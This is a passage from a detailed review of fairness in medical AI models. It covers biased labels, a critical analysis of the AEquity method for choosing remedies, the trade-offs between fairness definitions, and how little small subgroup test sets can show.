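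Simple arithmetic comes close to the measured result. Take 1,000 Hologic images, of which 500 are dense, 450 with grade C and 50 with grade D. Relabelling 30% of the grade C images moves 135 of them to the non-dense class, which then has 635 images. A 10% false positive rate allows about 63 of these above the threshold. Even if all 63 are mislabelled grade C images, they are only 47% of the 135. If the other grade C images have similar scores, about 47% of them are above the threshold too. Adding all 50 grade D images gives a true positive rate of about 0.52.

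Correct validation labels helped the smaller groups much less. The network gave lower scores to dense images from the mislabelled group, but the threshold depended mostly on Hologic images, whose labels were correct. The false positive rate for Fujifilm images also fell, from 0.069 to 0.013, which suggests that a lower threshold for that group could recover some of the missed cases. Stanley and colleagues did not test this.

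When a random third of the images included wrong labels and the threshold came from biased labels, the true positive rate fell to about 0.83 in all three thirds, so a developer who compared the groups would have found them equal. Errors in the largest group also lowered the true positive rates for the others, to 0.828 for GE images and 0.844 for Fujifilm images. The researchers studied only one amount of mislabelling, in one direction, and groups of scanners may differ more sharply than groups of patients.

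### Biased labels in the test set

Biased labels can also make a gap between groups look larger or smaller than it is. Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, measured this effect in breast MRI scans. Each tumour had one outline from an expert and one from software, and the software's outlines were less accurate for younger women.

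The researchers trained a network on expert outlines from equal numbers of women in three age groups, then scored the overlap between its predicted outlines and the test outlines from 0 to 1. The gap in scores between the youngest and oldest groups was 0.040 when the predictions were compared with expert outlines, and 0.056, or 40% larger, when the same predictions were compared with the software's outlines.

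They then trained a network on the software's outlines, again with equal numbers in each age group. Measured against expert outlines, the gap between the youngest and oldest women was 0.066, which is 66% larger than after training on expert outlines. Despite the equal numbers, the worse labels lowered the score more for the youngest women (from 0.730 to 0.680) than for the oldest (from 0.770 to 0.746).

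The size of this effect is uncertain. In another test, the researchers replaced the expert outlines in the training data with the software's for the oldest women whose tumours the software had outlined well. The gap rose to 0.057. They describe the rise as no meaningful change, but it is more than half the increase they attribute to training entirely on biased labels. The gap also had other causes. Younger women's tumours were larger and more varied, and a gap remained even when every age group had correct labels and the same number of difficult cases.

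Machine-made labels can also distort significance tests. Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026), in *False Confidence*, scored one network's outlines of neck bones and discs against expert outlines and against those of a similar network. The largest gap between age groups was 2.7 points on a 100-point scale against the expert outlines and 0.6 against the other network's. Yet only the smaller gap was statistically significant. The two networks had learned from some of the same expert labels and made similar mistakes, so scores against the other network's outlines varied only about a quarter as much within each age group. A developer who looked only at significance would have misjudged which comparison showed the larger gap.

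Biased test labels can make a successful correction look like a failure. Parikh and colleagues used the face photographs in which half of the women's outlines were too small, and trained a network to draw every outline in the style of the men's labels. This reduced the true gap between the sexes from 5.5 to 0.5 points. When measured against the recorded outlines, however, the gap rose from 11.5 to 12.0 points, because the network's correct outlines did not match the undersized ones recorded for women.

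### Balancing or enlarging a group with biased labels

Suppose a group supplies 10% of the training patients and 30% of its labels are wrong, while everyone else's are right. Under ordinary training, wrong labels carry 3% of the total weight. Balancing the two groups raises this to 15%. Recruiting patients until the group supplies half the data has the same effect if the new labels come from the same source. In the mammography experiment, label errors in a small group mostly affected that group, but errors in the largest group affected everyone. Balancing gives a small group much more influence, so its label errors could then affect other patients too, although Stanley and colleagues did not test this.

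Methods that give more weight to groups with higher loss can concentrate on wrong labels. In a simulation in *Focus on the Common Good* (2021), one of three groups had 20% of its training labels flipped. Its loss stayed higher than that of the other two, so Group DRO trained only on that group and ignored the small, correctly labelled group that most needed help. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) shows that forcing a model to treat groups equally according to biased labels can also lower accuracy for the group whose labels are correct.

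Collecting more data with the same label errors can make a model worse for the group, even if its learning curve, measured against those labels, keeps improving. In a smaller version of the face-photograph experiment, Parikh and colleagues trained a network on 2,949 images of men with correct outlines and 5,051 images of women, half of which had outlines that were too small. For women, the network's outlines had an 86.4% overlap with the correct ones. When the researchers left out all the images of women, this overlap rose to 95.8%. Training the original network further on 200 correctly outlined images raised its overlap for women to 96.3%.

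Training on more than 5,000 images of women had therefore made the network worse for women, and a few hundred correct labels were enough to undo the harm. The researchers ran each version only once, but a difference of more than nine points is unlikely to be due to chance. Leaving women out worked here because a network can learn most of what it needs to outline women's faces from men's. Lee and colleagues found that a network trained on heart scans without Black people did worse for Black people. A developer in that position would need scans from that group, with outlines from a more reliable source.

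## Can the right remedy be chosen in advance from a small sample?

Balancing the training data, recruiting more patients and relabelling all waste effort or do harm when they don't address the cause of a group's performance gap. Developers would therefore like to know which remedy a group needs before committing to one.

AEquity, a method from the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, is the most direct attempt to choose a remedy from a small sample. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, use less than 10% of a dataset to decide whether to balance the groups, collect more patients from one of them or change the label. Their detailed results support the method less than their headline figures do.

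### How AEquity works

The method uses an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input into a few numbers and then reconstruct the input from them. It does not predict a diagnosis. The more a group's patients differ from one another, the more examples the autoencoder should need to learn to reconstruct their data.

1. Collect a small sample with equal numbers from each group, and record every candidate label.
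2. Take the model that will make the predictions, freeze the layers that turn a patient's data into a list of numbers, and attach an autoencoder in place of the final classifier.
3. For patients from one group with one label, train the autoencoder on larger and larger samples. At each sample size $n$, record the average squared reconstruction error, $L_g$.
4. Fit a smooth curve to these errors and find the sample size at which it bends most sharply, using the second derivative. The logarithm of that size is the group's AEq.
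5. Repeat this for the other group, for both groups pooled and for every other candidate label.

In symbols,

$$\mathrm{AEq}_g = \log_2\left(\arg\max_n \frac{d^2 L_g}{dn^2}\right).$$

Suppose the error is 1.00 with 64 patients, 0.98 with 128, 0.60 with 256, 0.45 with 512 and 0.40 with 1,024. If each doubling counts as one step, the sharpest upward bend is at 256 patients, where the rapid fall ends, so AEq is 8. An AEq of 9 would mean the bend came at twice as many patients.

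This formula comes from *Autoencoders for sample size estimation for fully connected neural network classifiers* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2022), on which AEquity builds. An earlier version of the AEquity study, *An AI-Guided Data Centric Strategy to Detect and Mitigate Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2023), used the minimum of the second derivative instead, which would give 128 patients in the example. The algorithm printed in 2025 compares the second derivatives themselves. Anyone reproducing the method has to choose between these versions.

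The researchers distinguish three kinds of bias by comparing the groups' AEq values with each other and with the pooled value.

| Type | Definition | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | Patients from one group are less likely to be in the data | Pooled AEq is below both groups' values | Collect equal numbers from each group |
| Complexity bias | Patients with the condition vary more in one group | Pooled AEq is above at least one group's value | Collect from the group with the higher AEq |
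| Label bias | Labels are wrong at different rates in each group | The groups' AEq values differ | Use the label with the smallest difference |

The pooled value is based on the idea that data from similar groups helps the autoencoder learn about each of them, while data from dissimilar groups makes its task harder. But a difference between the groups' own values could mean either that the label is biased or that illness is more varied in one group, and the method includes no other measurement to distinguish these explanations.

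### What the bend in the curve measures

The theory assumes that an autoencoder and a classifier learn at similar rates when the label captures everything meaningful in the data. X-rays rarely meet this condition because they also vary with a patient's build and position, which an autoencoder has to reproduce but a pneumonia classifier can ignore.

In 2022, Gulamali and colleagues tested the idea on eight image datasets. Beyond the bend, the rank correlation between the autoencoder's error and a classifier's AUROC was between 0.94 and 0.97 in six of them and 0.21 in a set of larger photographs. The eighth set was random noise, with nothing to learn. Both quantities usually improve as the sample grows, which makes the high correlations less impressive. The correlations also don't show that the method can compare patient groups within one dataset.

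The bend may also be a poor guide to the value of recruiting more patients. The learning curves that Chen and colleagues fitted have the form $\alpha n^{-\beta} + \delta$, whose second derivative is always largest at the smallest sample. A bend at a larger sample must therefore come from an early phase in which the model learns little. The bend marks roughly where useful learning starts, but a developer with thousands of patients needs to know how fast the error is still falling.

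### The health-cost data

The first test used the records in which Obermeyer and colleagues had found that medical costs understate Black patients' needs. Gulamali and colleagues took 1,024 of the 49,618 patients, half Black and half white, and calculated AEq under three labels, separately for patients with high and low predicted risk. The table shows the difference in AEq between Black and white patients.

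| Label | High risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| Avoidable costs | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| Active chronic conditions | 0.06 | 0.34 |

A difference of 0.47 means the bend came at about 1.4 times as many patients in one group as in the other. For active chronic conditions, the difference among high-risk patients did not differ significantly from zero. The rule therefore picks active chronic conditions, which Obermeyer and colleagues had already identified as the least biased of the three labels.

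This result from a small sample is encouraging, but it is a single correct choice among three labels, and the researchers already knew the answer. The method also barely distinguished between the two cost labels, even though in the original study a model trained on avoidable costs selected considerably more Black patients than one trained on total costs.

### The chest X-rays

For the second test, the researchers calculated AEq for nine findings using 512 Black and 512 white patients from the Boston X-ray collection. They used these values to choose patients for a set of 30,000 X-rays, and compared the resulting models with models trained on data collected without them. The table shows AUROC before and after, for a network pretrained on other medical images.

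| Finding | White patients | Black patients | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.76 → 0.76 | 0.75 → 0.76 | 96.5% |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 0.69 → 0.70 | 0.64 → 0.69 | 90.6% |
| Widened centre of the chest | 0.62 → 0.61 | 0.60 → 0.61 | 69.9% |
| Opacity | 0.69 → 0.69 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 61.2% |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.75 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.79 | 60.0% |
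| Pneumonia | 0.67 → 0.65 | 0.64 → 0.64 | 59.5% |
| Pneumothorax | 0.73 → 0.73 | 0.68 → 0.70 | 49.4% |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.64 → 0.65 | 0.64 → 0.65 | 35.0% |
| Consolidation | 0.67 → 0.63 | 0.65 → 0.61 | 29.0% |

The researchers' main claim is that AEquity reduced the gap by between 29% and 96.5%. The largest reduction corresponds to a gain of about 0.01 for Black patients, because the gap was already small. For pneumonia, the gap narrowed because the model got worse for white patients. For consolidation, it narrowed while AUROC fell by 0.04 in both groups. The results for atelectasis and edema are much better, with gains of 0.05 and 0.07 for Black patients and no loss for white patients.

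However, the edema result does not support the printed rule. AEq was 8.78 for Black patients, 9.12 for white patients and 9.48 for the pooled data. Under the rule, white patients would be prioritised because they had the higher value, but the researchers added only Black patients. For pneumothorax, AEq was 10.10 for Black patients, 9.50 for white patients and 9.44 for the pooled data. The researchers followed the rule there by collecting equal numbers from both groups, so the pneumothorax improvement is evidence for ordinary balancing.

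The pneumothorax values raise two further problems. First, the groups differ significantly, by 0.60. The researchers treated a smaller difference of 0.47 in the cost data as a sign of label bias, but here they concluded that the problem was sampling. Second, an AEq of 10.10 corresponds to about 1,100 patients, but the sample included only 512 Black patients, so the estimate must come from resampling, extrapolation or a larger sample.

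The 2023 version includes a comparison by insurance that gives the rule better support. Among white patients with pneumothorax, AEq was 9.89 for those on Medicare, the US public insurance mainly for people over 65, and 8.71 for those with private insurance. The pooled value was 8.96. When the researchers followed the rule and prioritised patients without private insurance, AUROC for Medicare patients rose from 0.59 to 0.65 with 8,192 training images.

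### The comparison with balanced ERM

The researchers also report that AEquity outperforms balanced ERM in tests with a vision transformer, a newer type of image network. For four of the nine findings, they kept the groups' natural proportions, which the printed algorithm doesn't include as an option. For the other five, they prioritised one group, and whether AEquity outperforms balanced ERM depends on the measure. The first three columns of numbers show AUROC for Black patients, and the last two show the size of the gap between Black and white patients.

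| Finding | No intervention | Balanced ERM | AEquity | Gap, balanced ERM | Gap, AEquity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.7710 | 0.7706 | 0.7836 | 0.0066 | 0.0054 |
| Consolidation | 0.7372 | 0.7361 | 0.7443 | 0.0536 | 0.0505 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.8611 | 0.8647 | 0.8632 | 0.0007 | 0.0001 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.7439 | 0.7408 | 0.7374 | 0.0731 | 0.0701 |
| Atelectasis | 0.8463 | 0.8457 | 0.8396 | 0.0051 | 0.0030 |

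AEquity produced a smaller gap than balanced ERM for all five findings, but it gave Black patients a higher AUROC for only two and a lower one for three. The two methods' 95% confidence intervals for Black patients overlap for every finding except pneumonia, where AEquity did better, and atelectasis, where it did worse. For atelectasis and pneumothorax, Black patients would have had a higher AUROC with no intervention.

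With an older type of network that had not been trained on medical images, the gap was smaller under AEquity for seven findings and the same for two. The largest difference was 0.69 percentage points. The researchers report only the gaps for this comparison, so it does not show whether the network performed better for Black patients.

The recommended remedy also depended on the network. For pneumothorax, the researchers balanced the data for the first network but prioritised one group for the vision transformer. For edema, they added only Black patients for the first network but kept the natural proportions for the vision transformer. This dependence is consistent with the method, because AEq is specific to a model, but it makes AEquity a risky basis for a recruitment campaign that may outlast several generations of models.

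### Deaths in a national health survey

The third test used 47,261 records from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which collects examination, laboratory and questionnaire data from people across the United States. The researchers calculated AEq from 400 records to choose a period over which to predict death. AEq differed between Black and white people by 1.00 for death within one year and by 0.60 for death within five years, so the researchers chose five years.

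Several values for five-year deaths do not match the conclusions. AEq was 7.00 for white people, 6.60 for Black people and 7.00 for the pooled data, so the difference between the groups is 0.40, not 0.60. The researchers write that the pooled value was significantly larger than both groups' values, but it equals the value for white people. By the printed rule, a developer would prioritise white people, who had the higher AEq, but the researchers prioritised Black people. A misprint could explain some of these mismatches.

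They report that AEquity reduced the gap in AUROC by up to 80%, or 0.08, which implies a fall from about 0.10 to 0.02. However, they compared a model predicting death within one year, trained on the natural mix of people, with a model predicting death within five years, trained on extra data from Black people, so the outcome changed as well as the data. Death within one year is also a separate outcome, not an incorrect version of death within five years, and a hospital that needs to predict the first cannot use a prediction of the second instead.

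### Similar learnability and valid labels

A small difference in AEq does not show that a label is valid. The autoencoder reconstructs patients' data, and the label only determines which patients it trains on. Suppose doctors miss a third of the cases in group B at random. The recorded cases are still typical of the group, so if illness is equally varied in both groups, their AEq values will be about the same even though the recorded risk in group B is a third too low.

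A meaningless label, such as whether a patient was born on an even date, can also pass, because the two patient groups would have similar AEq values as long as their data were equally varied. A correct label can fail if the disease takes more forms in one group than in the other. Gulamali and colleagues state in the 2022 paper that their estimate, "by design, does not account for label quality".

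AEq may still help narrow down a list of labels that clinicians consider reasonable. In the cost data, its result probably reflected differences in health between Black and white patients whose care cost the same. Such a result is a reason to investigate a label, but someone still has to compare the label with a better measure of what the hospital wants to predict.

### Independent evidence

No independent team appears to have replicated AEquity or published a detailed critique of it. An early version received an honorable mention in NCATS's *Bias Detection Tools in Health Care Challenge* in 2023. NCATS, a centre of the US National Institutes of Health, also helped to fund the research. In Mount Sinai's *New AI Tool Addresses Accuracy and Fairness in Data*, David Reich, the hospital's president and a co-author of the paper, said the approach addresses "the root of the problem before it impacts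 patient care". All three tests used existing datasets, so they do not show what happens when a hospital recruits patients based on the method's results.

### Simpler checks

Developers can answer parts of the same question with simpler checks, each of which has its own blind spot.

| Check | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Error rates and AUROC by group | Labelled test patients from each group | Wrong labels, and the cause of any gap |
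| Relabelling a sample | Often hundreds of expert readings per group | Errors that the experts share with the original labels |
| Comparison with a separate outcome | Later deaths, test results or similar records | Other reasons why the outcome differs between groups |
| Learning curve for each group | Enough labelled patients to train on several sample sizes | Wrong labels, and differences between current and future patients |
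| Latent separation | A trained model and labelled patients from each group | Wrong labels, and whether a group that lies far from the others will benefit |
| Mean discrepancy | Predictions and the group's overall outcome rate | False alarms and missed cases that cancel out |
| AEquity | About 400 to 1,000 labelled patients | Whether a difference comes from the label or from the disease |

Comparing error rates is the easiest place to start. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* describes a test on the Stanford X-rays in which researchers set the threshold so that the overall false positive rate was 20%, then subtracted each group's false positive rate from its true positive rate. For fluid around the lungs, this difference was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients than the average across groups. Such a comparison can identify an underperforming group, but it doesn't show which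 remedy would help.

Latent separation, which Alloula and colleagues proposed, is the closest alternative to AEquity's comparison of separate and pooled data.

A fixed protocol that combines several checks can still fail. In *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care*, Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An (2026) designed an audit that specifies a remedy for each problem in advance. They tried part of it on a model that predicts which diabetes patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Weighting patients by race and recording which data were missing reduced the largest difference between racial groups in the share of patients flagged from 0.206 to 0.124. But AUROC fell from 0.648 to 0.640, and the differences between the groups' error rates grew. In a separate test on insurance claims, the difference in the share flagged rose from 0.693 to 0.730.

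Another option is to adjust data collection as results come in. *Exploring Entropy-based Active Learning for Fair Brain Segmentation* (2026) tested this on brain scans designed so that one group's anatomy was harder to outline. Choosing the scans the model was least certain about often gave the worst results, because it tended to add scans from the easier group. Favouring whichever group had the worst results reduced the gap between groups by about 86% when the anatomical differences were subtle. However, if a group scored badly because its labels were wrong, this approach could keep collecting more wrong labels.

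### An order of checks for one hospital

It makes sense to start with the simplest checks and to verify the labels before trying any remedy that depends on them. Suppose a hospital trains a pneumonia model on X-rays from 18,000 patients in group A and 2,000 in group B. It then tests the model on 1,000 other patients from each group, 100 of whom are recorded as having pneumonia. Using the same threshold for both groups, the model detects 80% of the recorded cases in group A and 60% in group B.

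The team first checks whether chance or the threshold explains the 20-point gap. The gap's 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 to 32 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The false positive rate is 10% in group A and 6% in group B. If the team lowers group B's threshold until its false positive rate is also 10%, the model detects 70% of that group's cases, so the threshold accounts for about half of the gap. AUROC is 0.93 in group A and 0.90 in group B, which suggests that the model also ranks group B's patients less well.

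Next, experts check the labels by rereading 840 X-rays, 210 with each label from each group, without seeing the recorded label or the patient's group. At 2 to 15 minutes per image, this takes 28 to 210 hours. The experts confirm nearly all the recorded cases, but they also find pneumonia in 1% of group A's X-rays recorded as healthy and 6% of group B's. Among group B's 1,000 test patients, this implies about 54 missed cases in addition to the 100 recorded ones, so the records omit 35% of the group's cases, compared with about 8% in group A.

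Recruiting more patients from group B now would add more missed cases, and balancing would give more weight to the existing ones. The experts therefore relabel group B's training X-rays and both groups' test X-rays, and the team retrains the model. Measured against the new labels, AUROC is 0.93 in group A and 0.88 in group B. Group B's AUROC is lower than before because the newly found cases are harder to see.

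The team then tries balanced ERM, since it needs no new patients. Over five training runs, it raises group B's average AUROC from 0.880 to 0.884, a gain smaller than the usual difference between two runs. The team could also calculate AEq at this stage, but a learning curve is a more direct way to judge whether to recruit more patients.

The team draws the curve by training the model on all the patients from group A and 500, 1,000 or 2,000 patients from group B. AUROC for group B is 0.820, 0.855 and 0.880, respectively. The second doubling added about 0.7 times as much as the first. If this pattern continues, 4,000 patients would bring AUROC to about 0.90, and further doublings would level off at about 0.94. Recruiting more patients from group B therefore looks worthwhile. If the curve had been flat, the team would have looked for more information about each patient, such as a second X-ray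 view or a blood test.

The hospital recruits the next 2,000 patients from its own wards, because patients from elsewhere may differ in ways the curve does not capture. It also sets aside some additional patients for testing, since the 154 cases in group B's test set are too few to confirm a rise of 0.02 reliably.

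## Which gaps should be closed, and how can anyone tell that a remedy worked?

Developers need to decide what a remedy should achieve before they can judge whether it worked, because a remedy can help the worst-served group and still leave a gap, or close a gap without helping anyone. The two main aims are equal performance across groups and minimax fairness, which means the best attainable performance for the worst-served group.

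### Definitions

*Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* gives a formal definition of equal performance. If $d$ is a measure such as AUROC, the gap for group $g$ is

$$\Delta_g = d(\text{patients in } g) - d(\text{all other patients}),$$

and a model is fairer than another if its gap is closer to zero.

Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, start from each group's average loss, $L_g(h)$. They call a model Pareto-efficient if no other available model has a lower loss for one group without a higher loss for another. From the set of efficient models, $\mathcal{P}$, they choose the one whose highest group loss is lowest:

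$$h^* = \arg\min_{h \in \mathcal{P}} \; \max_g \; L_g(h).$$

Group DRO pursues the same goal without the efficiency condition, which rules out models that needlessly harm a group other than the worst-off one.

*Fairness With Minimal Harm* (2019) combines the two ideas and chooses the efficient model with the smallest gap. With only two groups, this is also the minimax model, but with three the choices can differ. Suppose that, in three groups, efficient model X has losses of 0.10, 0.19 and 0.20, and efficient model Y has losses of 0.14, 0.13 and 0.21. Y has the smaller gap between its best and worst groups (0.08 against 0.10), but X has the lower maximum loss (0.20 against 0.21).

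### Equality at the better-served group's expense

In an earlier example, 10% of the 9,000 patients in group A and 30% of the 1,000 in group B were ill. A crude model had to predict the same risk for everyone. The table shows each group's squared loss under different predictions.

| Model | Predicted risk | Loss, group A | Loss, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 12% | 0.090 | 0.242 | 0.152 |
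| Balanced ERM | 20% | 0.100 | 0.220 | 0.120 |
| Minimax | 30% | 0.130 | 0.210 | 0.080 |
| Minimax, then worsened for group A | 44.6% for A, 30% for B | 0.210 | 0.210 | 0 |
| Equal losses from a single prediction | 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0 |

Noise alone gives group B a loss of 0.21, which no prediction can reduce. To make the losses equal, the developer has to raise group A's loss from 0.13 to 0.21, which doesn't help group B. This also requires knowing each patient's group. If everyone must get the same prediction, the only one with equal losses is 50%, which is worse for both groups than the minimax prediction. Martinez and colleagues proved more generally that a model with equal losses is never better for any group than the minimax model.

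A model that could tell the groups apart would predict 10% for group A and 30% for group B, with losses of 0.09 and 0.21. Its gap of 0.12 is larger than the crude minimax model's 0.08, so a developer who compared only the gaps would choose the minimax model, even though the other model is better for group A and no worse for group B.

Ferrante and Echeveste point out that a developer can narrow a gap just by replacing some predictions with coin tosses. If a model is right for 90% of group A and 80% of group B, tossing a coin for half the patients in each group lowers these figures to 70% and 65% and halves the gap. They recommend reporting performance for every group alongside the gap.

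### The arguments for each aim

The best argument for equal performance is that patients are entitled to the same standard of care whichever group they belong to. Relative performance can also matter when patients compete for something scarce, such as a doctor's time. Requiring equality also keeps developers under pressure to improve. A model is minimax fair if no available model does better for the group it serves worst, so a developer with poor data on group B can meet that standard without collecting better data.

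The main objection is that developers may reach equality by levelling down, which means making groups worse off to close a gap. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), by Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, criticises fairness methods that do this, as equal-error penalties did on the chest X-rays. In medicine, levelling down may also breach the duty to avoid harm.

Minimax fairness avoids pointless harm, but it doesn't limit how much other groups can be harmed to help the worst-off group. In the table, moving from balanced ERM to the minimax model lowers the loss by 0.01 for each of 1,000 patients in group B and raises it by 0.03 for each of 9,000 patients in group A. Group A's total loss rises by 27 times as much as group B's falls. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell instead propose setting a minimum acceptable level of performance. A hospital might require a sensitivity of at least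 80% in every group. This can limit the harm to other groups, but someone has to justify the chosen level.

Martinez and colleagues tested their method on intensive-care notes, predicting deaths in eight groups defined by age, ethnicity and whether the patient died.

| Model | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 89.5 | 19.0 |
| Equal sampling of the eight groups | 79.4 | 66.8 |
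| Minimax | 76.2 | 72.6 |
| Minimax, adjusted to equalise accuracy | 72.4 | 72.0 |

The final adjustment lowered average accuracy by almost four points without helping the worst group. The large earlier gains are less informative about demographic gaps because the groups were defined partly by outcome. Much of the improvement probably came from predicting death more often, and lowering the decision threshold might have had a similar effect.

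The two aims conflict only when a developer can no longer improve predictions for the worst-served group. Until then, improving those predictions serves both aims. It makes sense to treat a gap as a reason to investigate, and to avoid closing it by making predictions worse for others.

### Harder diagnosis or poorer measurement

Some gaps may exist because a condition is harder to diagnose in one group, not because the model is defective. Older patients often have several illnesses at once, and the signs of one can obscure another. Petersen and colleagues also mention hormone levels, which matter for many diagnoses and fluctuate more in women.

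But how hard a group is to diagnose depends on what the hospital measures, and adding a hormone test could make diagnosis easier. Ultrasound images of obese patients tend to be lower in quality, and some groups may be scanned on different equipment or at a different stage of disease. Petersen and colleagues therefore recommend working with clinicians to find measurements that would help the group that is harder to diagnose. Even when older patients have several illnesses, missing measurements may be part of the difficulty, since an earlier X-ray can help distinguish an old scar from new pneumonia.

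This is a strong argument against calling a gap unavoidable, but it doesn't show that every gap is worth closing. Extra tests cost money and can burden patients. Hospitals could have specialists diagnose a sample of patients twice, with and without the extra information. If the information doesn't improve their diagnoses, collecting it for everyone is harder to justify.

Differences in how hard cases are to detect can also hide a model's worse performance for one group. Ferrante and Echeveste note that people with poor access to care often arrive with more advanced disease, which is easier to detect. Suppose a model detects 90% of advanced cases in both groups, but 60% of early cases in group A and only 40% in group B. If half of group A's cases and 80% of group B's are advanced, the model detects 75% of all cases in group A and 80% in group B. Group B appears better served, although the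 model is worse at catching its early cases.

### When measures disagree about who is worse off

In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognise an enlarged heart on Stanford chest X-rays. How the model's results for Black and white patients compare depends on the measure used.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy | AUROC |
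|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black patients | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| White patients | 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

The model missed more of the enlarged hearts among white patients, but it raised more false alarms among Black patients and was less accurate for them overall. The AUROCs for the two groups were almost the same.

Some of these disagreements are unavoidable when a disease is more common in one group. Suppose a model predicts a risk of either 10% or 50% for every patient, and both predictions are perfectly calibrated in each of two groups of 1,000. The hospital flags patients whose predicted risk is above 30%.

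| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a predicted risk of 50% | 200 | 600 |
| Patients with a predicted risk of 10% | 800 | 400 |
| Patients with the disease | 180 | 340 |
| True positive rate | 56% | 88% |
| False positive rate | 12% | 45% |
| AUROC, counting ties as half | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Calibration is perfect and the AUROCs are nearly equal, but group A has far more missed cases and group B has far more false alarms. The model treats patients with the same risk the same way in both groups. The errors differ because group B has more patients above the threshold.

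The hospital could make both error rates roughly equal by flagging a random quarter of group A's low-risk patients and not flagging a random quarter of group B's high-risk patients. The true positive rate would then be about 67% in both groups and the false positive rate about 34%. But the hospital would be flagging 200 patients in group A with a 10% risk while leaving out 150 patients in group B with a 50% risk.

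A short proof shows that the conflict is general. Let $p$ be the disease rate in a group, $s_1$ the average predicted risk among its ill patients and $s_0$ the average among its healthy ones. If the predictions are calibrated, their overall average equals the disease rate:

$$p = p\,s_1 + (1-p)\,s_0.$$

For given values of $s_1$ and $s_0$, only one disease rate satisfies this equation, unless prediction is perfect ($s_1 = 1$ and $s_0 = 0$). An imperfect calibrated model therefore cannot have the same averages in two groups with different disease rates. Equal true and false positive rates at every threshold would make the averages equal, so the model cannot have equal rates at every threshold either, though they may match at one. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, cite a 2016 paper by Kleinberg and colleagues on this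 conflict and conclude that developers must make trade-offs between fairness criteria.

The same tension appears in real models. For *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays, using six training methods. Among the models that predicted "no finding", those with smaller gaps in error rates tended to have larger gaps in calibration error. The correlation was −0.85 for age, −0.73 for sex and −0.64 for race.

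The most important measure depends on how the hospital uses the prediction. If a doctor and patient use the predicted risk to decide about surgery, that risk should be calibrated. If software flags patients automatically, the error rates at its threshold matter more, although a threshold set on biased labels can distort them. Developers should choose the main measure before they see the results. Otherwise, they can try several and report whichever improved.

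### What a small test group can show

Suppose a group's test set includes 40 patients with the disease, and the model detects 32 of them. The estimated true positive rate is 80%. A common formula for the 95% confidence interval, which works reasonably well in small samples, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $\hat p = 0.8$, $n = 40$ and $z = 1.96$. The interval runs from 65.2% to 89.5%. If a remedy raises the number of detected cases to 36, the estimate is 90% and the interval runs from 76.9% to 96.0%, so the two intervals overlap considerably.

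Testing both models on the same patients gives a more precise comparison, because only patients whose result changed affect it. But if the new model finds four additional cases and loses none, chance alone would make all four changes go in the same direction one time in eight. The new model would need to find six additional cases without losing any, a rise of 15 percentage points, to meet the usual 5% standard. A developer needs about 250 patients with the disease to estimate a true positive rate of 80% to within five percentage points. If 10% of the group has the disease, that means testing about 2,500 people.

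Many medical datasets are much smaller than this. *Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (Feeney, Williams and colleagues, 2025) tested two published models that detect aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, from heart ultrasound. The study had 599 labelled scans from a Boston hospital, including 505 from white patients, 43 from Asian patients, 27 from Black patients and 17 from Latino patients. The table shows one model's average results on three test sets.

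| Group | Balanced accuracy (%) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| White | 73.6 | 62.7 to 83.8 |
| Black | 62.7 | 0 to 100 |
| Asian | 59.7 | 33.3 to 100 |
| Latino | 88.7 | 33.3 to 100 |
| Women | 80.5 | 62.0 to 94.2 |
| Men | 69.8 | 50.3 to 83.9 |

The three test sets each had only four or five scans from Black patients, and the model's AUROC for them was 0.50, 1.00 and 0.50. With so few scans, the model could be perfect for Black patients or useless for them. The difference between women and men was more than ten points, but it was not statistically significant either.

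Finding no significant gap between groups does not show that a model works equally well for them. Feeney and colleagues concluded that there was not enough evidence to show that either model was suitable for the sex, racial and ethnic groups they studied. American Indian and Pacific Islander patients each made up less than 2% of every public heart-ultrasound dataset the researchers examined that recorded race. Sampling more patients at random would add few people from these groups, so the researchers suggest recruiting them specifically.

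### Groups that the records hide

Broad patient categories give more precise estimates but can hide differences within them. Suppose a model detects 80% of cases among both white and Asian patients. If two-thirds of the Asian patients with the disease are Chinese and one-third are Indian, the model could be detecting 90% of cases among the Chinese patients and only 60% among the Indian patients.

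*Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) compared five risk scores across 26 detailed racial and ethnic groups, using data from 418,000 emergency department visits. According to Medical Xpress (2023), differences within a broad racial category were often greater than those between broad categories. However, detailed groups contain fewer patients, and the best and worst of 26 results will differ somewhat by chance, so a developer who finds a failing group this way should confirm the result on new patients.

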